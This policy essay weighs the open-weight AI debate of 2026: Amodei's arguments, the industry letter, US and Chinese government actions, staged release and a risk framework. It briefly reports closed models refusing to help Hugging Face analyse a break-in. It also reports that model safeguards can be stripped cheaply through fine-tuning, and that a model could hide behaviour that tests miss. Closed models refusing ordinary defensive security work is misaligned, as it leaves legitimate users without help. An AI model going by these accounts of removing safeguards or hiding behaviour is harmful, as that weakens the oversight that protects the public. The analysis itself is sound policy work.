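The two sides therefore disagree about less than the headlines suggested. Amodei says the letter claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejects both claims and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter is more tentative about safeguards than he implies, saying only that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

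### Who gains from each position

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business in closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that Anthropic could also afford mandatory tests more easily than a small team could. To address this, Amodei proposes exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but doesn't want AI labs alone to set the threshold for exemption.

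The letter's signatories, Nvidia above all, also have money at stake. Two of them, Fireworks AI and Together AI, sell access to open models. Another, the delivery company DoorDash, uses Kimi in an internal system.

A commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, particularly one that outsiders can't verify, such as Anthropic's count of attempts to distil Claude through its own service. But an interest doesn't make a claim false. For example, the time needed to test a vaccine doesn't depend on who mentions it. Amodei also opposes a ban that he acknowledges would protect American AI companies from competition, so on that point he is arguing against a fairly obvious interest of his own company.

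### What the US and Chinese governments have done

By late November 2026 the US government had imposed no general restriction on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might not have stopped Americans from using the models, because it mainly limits what American firms can sell to the listed company. Hugging Face, for example, ran GLM-5.2 in July although the model's developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was already on the list.

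The US government has mostly tried persuasion. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A Reuters report of 20 November, in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), says officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The firmest action was a set of new rules restricting remote access to advanced American computing hardware, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The rules may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

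China has gone further towards controlling releases. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also immediately requires companies to register before exporting any of these technologies, until the final rules take effect. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

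New open releases would be easy to approve under the draft. In its question-and-answer text, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, which in effect means approval on filing. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the new system hasn't stopped very large releases.

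The draft would still give Beijing an export check that it could tighten later. It would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong coding model can do some of both, so the draft's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret those entries. On the registration form, exporters also state who will receive the technology and in which country, which a company posting weights for anyone to download can't know. Ordinary online access from abroad isn't covered, so a Chinese company may find it simpler to sell access to a model than to give it away.

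### Can defenders keep up?

The letter's argument about defenders mentions only cyberattacks, while Amodei's main example is a virus. Each side has picked the field that suits it.

#### Software

Developers can sometimes find and fix a software flaw quickly, but getting everyone to install the fix takes longer. Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited on 12 May, but the worm still disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organisations. A better AI model might have found the flaw sooner, but it wouldn't have made the hospitals update their machines.

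Mishcon de Reya adds that attackers can reuse a working exploit and need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. But one repair protects everyone who installs it, and a company can search its own code before it ships the product. Whether these defenders' advantages outweigh the attackers' probably varies between organisations.

Recent events support both sides. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse a break-in when closed models refused to help. But attackers are also using open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the House's committee on China. The case is serious, but it doesn't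 show that the attacker needed an open model or that a closed one would have refused.

The letter's case depends on defenders having the staff and hardware to use the models they download, and having no other way to get equally good ones. If closed providers approved security teams in advance, those teams could use capable models without attackers getting access too, but any organisation too small or obscure to get approved would be left out.

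#### Biology

Vaccines are much slower. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and governments paid for factories before the trials had finished. Even so, only about half the world's population had received a full course by the end of 2021. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, as evidence that defence takes several years in the best case.

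Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's sequence. Most of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution, which AI would have done little to shorten. Giving every biologist a better model would therefore mainly speed up design, which was already fast.

Amodei's argument has a gap concerning the physical work an attacker must do to make and spread a virus, which includes obtaining materials and dealing with failed experiments. He assumes that sufficiently capable models may let people do this work quickly with widely available materials. His post doesn't show that any current model makes this possible, and he says that tests should settle the question.

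There are other defences besides vaccines. Tse and colleagues mention requiring DNA suppliers to check the sequences customers order, which could stop an attack before it begins. Stocks of masks and better ventilation would help against many viruses. Governments and companies could pay for all of these measures now, and none depends much on defenders being able to download a model.

The claim that wide access favours defenders is fairly strong for companies with good security teams, doubtful for organisations that patch slowly, and weak for pandemics. A general answer for open models would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

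### Mandatory tests

Amodei wants developers to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Unlike a rule about openness, testing can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and its results differ by field.

He doesn't say in his post what test result should stop a release, or who would decide. A threshold for testing is also hard to set, because one based on training computation would miss small models and modifications that need little computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the EU's threshold for treating someone as the provider of a modified model.

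Testing also needs an authority that can act on the results. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 days before Moonshot released the weights, but neither had any power over the company. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. China's draft ban on exporting malicious-code technology suggests some shared concern about cyberattacks, though China may also want to keep a useful weapon to itself.

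### Release in stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step, with a reason for each step:

- Defenders get early access to the model over the internet, so that they can repair systems before attackers have it.
- Vetted defenders get to fine-tune it, which lets them build their own tools for detecting attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers study the weights directly.
- The public gets monitored access, so the company can see how people misuse the model before it gives up control.

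The company can publish the weights last, and it notes that a model it holds back could become safer to release once defences improve.

This would help most with software, where a head start of weeks or months can be useful. Defenders benefit only if

head start > time to find the flaws + time to repair them + time to install the repairs.

The intervals below give a rough idea of whether that is realistic.

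| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4: preview to release of the weights | 23 days |
| Microsoft's 2017 patch to the WannaCry attack | 59 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview to a reportedly comparable open model | About 5 months |
| Coronavirus sequence to first fully tested vaccine | Almost 11 months |

Mistral's preview gave governments and security firms a little over three weeks with Large 4. That is long enough to find some problems but shorter than the 59 days that proved too few in 2017. Because training continued during the preview, Mistral's partners tested a slightly different version from the one the public later downloaded.

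The five-month figure comes from the House report. An American developer, unnamed in the report's foreword, said in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. Five months is a useful lead for software companies that had access to Mythos, but it is less than half the time the fastest vaccine took to develop.

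Zhipu's model was probably GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release because Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate it first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. The House report says that the US standards agency identified Zhipu's model as the open model most capable of cyberattacks so far, and that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If the two are the same model, a developer can follow every stage carefully and still publish something dangerous. The stages gave defenders time, but they were separate from the decision to publish the weights.

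Intermediate stages between closed and open release also carry some risk. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. They needed only ten examples and spent less than $0.20. A company that hosts fine-tuning can close such an account, but only if it monitors for misuse.

Thinking Machines has not yet published its criteria for each step of a staged release, or said what should halt the process and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, staged release is only a good intention, and a company under pressure from a rival could go through the stages in a few days.

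### The risk management framework of November 2026

The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, by Tse and colleagues at the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, addresses some of these questions. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models, open or closed.

Its main rule is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because it lacks the protection of filters and account bans. Under this rule, developers should test the worst that a well-resourced group could do with the weights after fine-tuning them, and give auditors full access.

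The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is green if its risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards, and developers can release it fully. Developers should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers. A red model crosses a risk threshold, such as by giving serious help with biological weapons, and its developer should suspend the release. Developers should also check periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

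Four considerations decide the zone: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Developers make an overall judgement without scores or weights, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The last consideration is especially hard to apply, because Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but a downloadable model becomes available to every society at once. For example, South Korea's banks could withstand harm from a model that might overwhelm a small country's hospitals.

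The framework is also voluntary, and the company that helped write it decides which zone its own models belong in. The framework acknowledges that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped and that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend responses by the wider community.

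It is still more specific than the industry letter or Amodei's post about how open models should be treated differently. It also comes partly from a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open models, so it is a plausible starting point for the cooperation that global testing would need.

### Restrictions by country of origin

The two House committees want limits on Chinese models in particular. Their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having companies keep a record of the AI components in their products (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

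The committees' main worry is dependence on Chinese models. American phone companies bought cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE for years after Congress's intelligence committee warned about it, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison with AI models is only partly convincing, because Beijing can't switch off or alter a model that a company already runs on its own machines. Dependence is more likely to come from needing the next version, which may have a stricter licence or not be released.

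Companies that use Chinese models say they have taken precautions. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs only a limited number, through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters said it had substantially retrained Alibaba's Qwen and keeps the model on its own systems. Hosting the models this way protects customers' data, but a model could still have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House's China committee, says risks remain even when companies run the models themselves.

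A ban limited to contractors and power stations would be fairly easy to enforce, since the government knows who they are. But it would do almost nothing about misuse, as Amodei argues, because criminals can download the same weights. A wider ban would be hard to police, because outsiders may learn only by luck which model a product is built on, as they did with Cursor's use of Kimi.

#### Driving users elsewhere

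Opponents of restriction argue that if one country limits open models, people will use another country's. The industry letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Gomes argues more broadly that most countries can't train advanced models, so open weights are one of their few routes to AI that they control. Gomes expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push users towards foreign providers and unmonitored copies, where oversight is weaker.

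The evidence that people would get around limits on open releases comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade rules, but not how many would switch models. OpenRouter's figures are more relevant. Its three most used models in October were Chinese, so developers who lost access to an American open model would have alternatives.

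The argument depends on users having an equally good substitute. It works well for a model like Inkling, which had stronger open rivals when it came out, but fails for the most capable open model in the world, because users have no equal to switch to. It would also fail if the United States and China both held back models above some level of danger, at least until a third country caught up.

Gomes proposes putting controls into the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of what they run and limit large jobs that haven't been checked, and an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This would give governments some control after release, which no licence or test can provide. But replacing the chips already in use would take years, and the two desktop computers that run Muse Spark Open would keep working without the controls.
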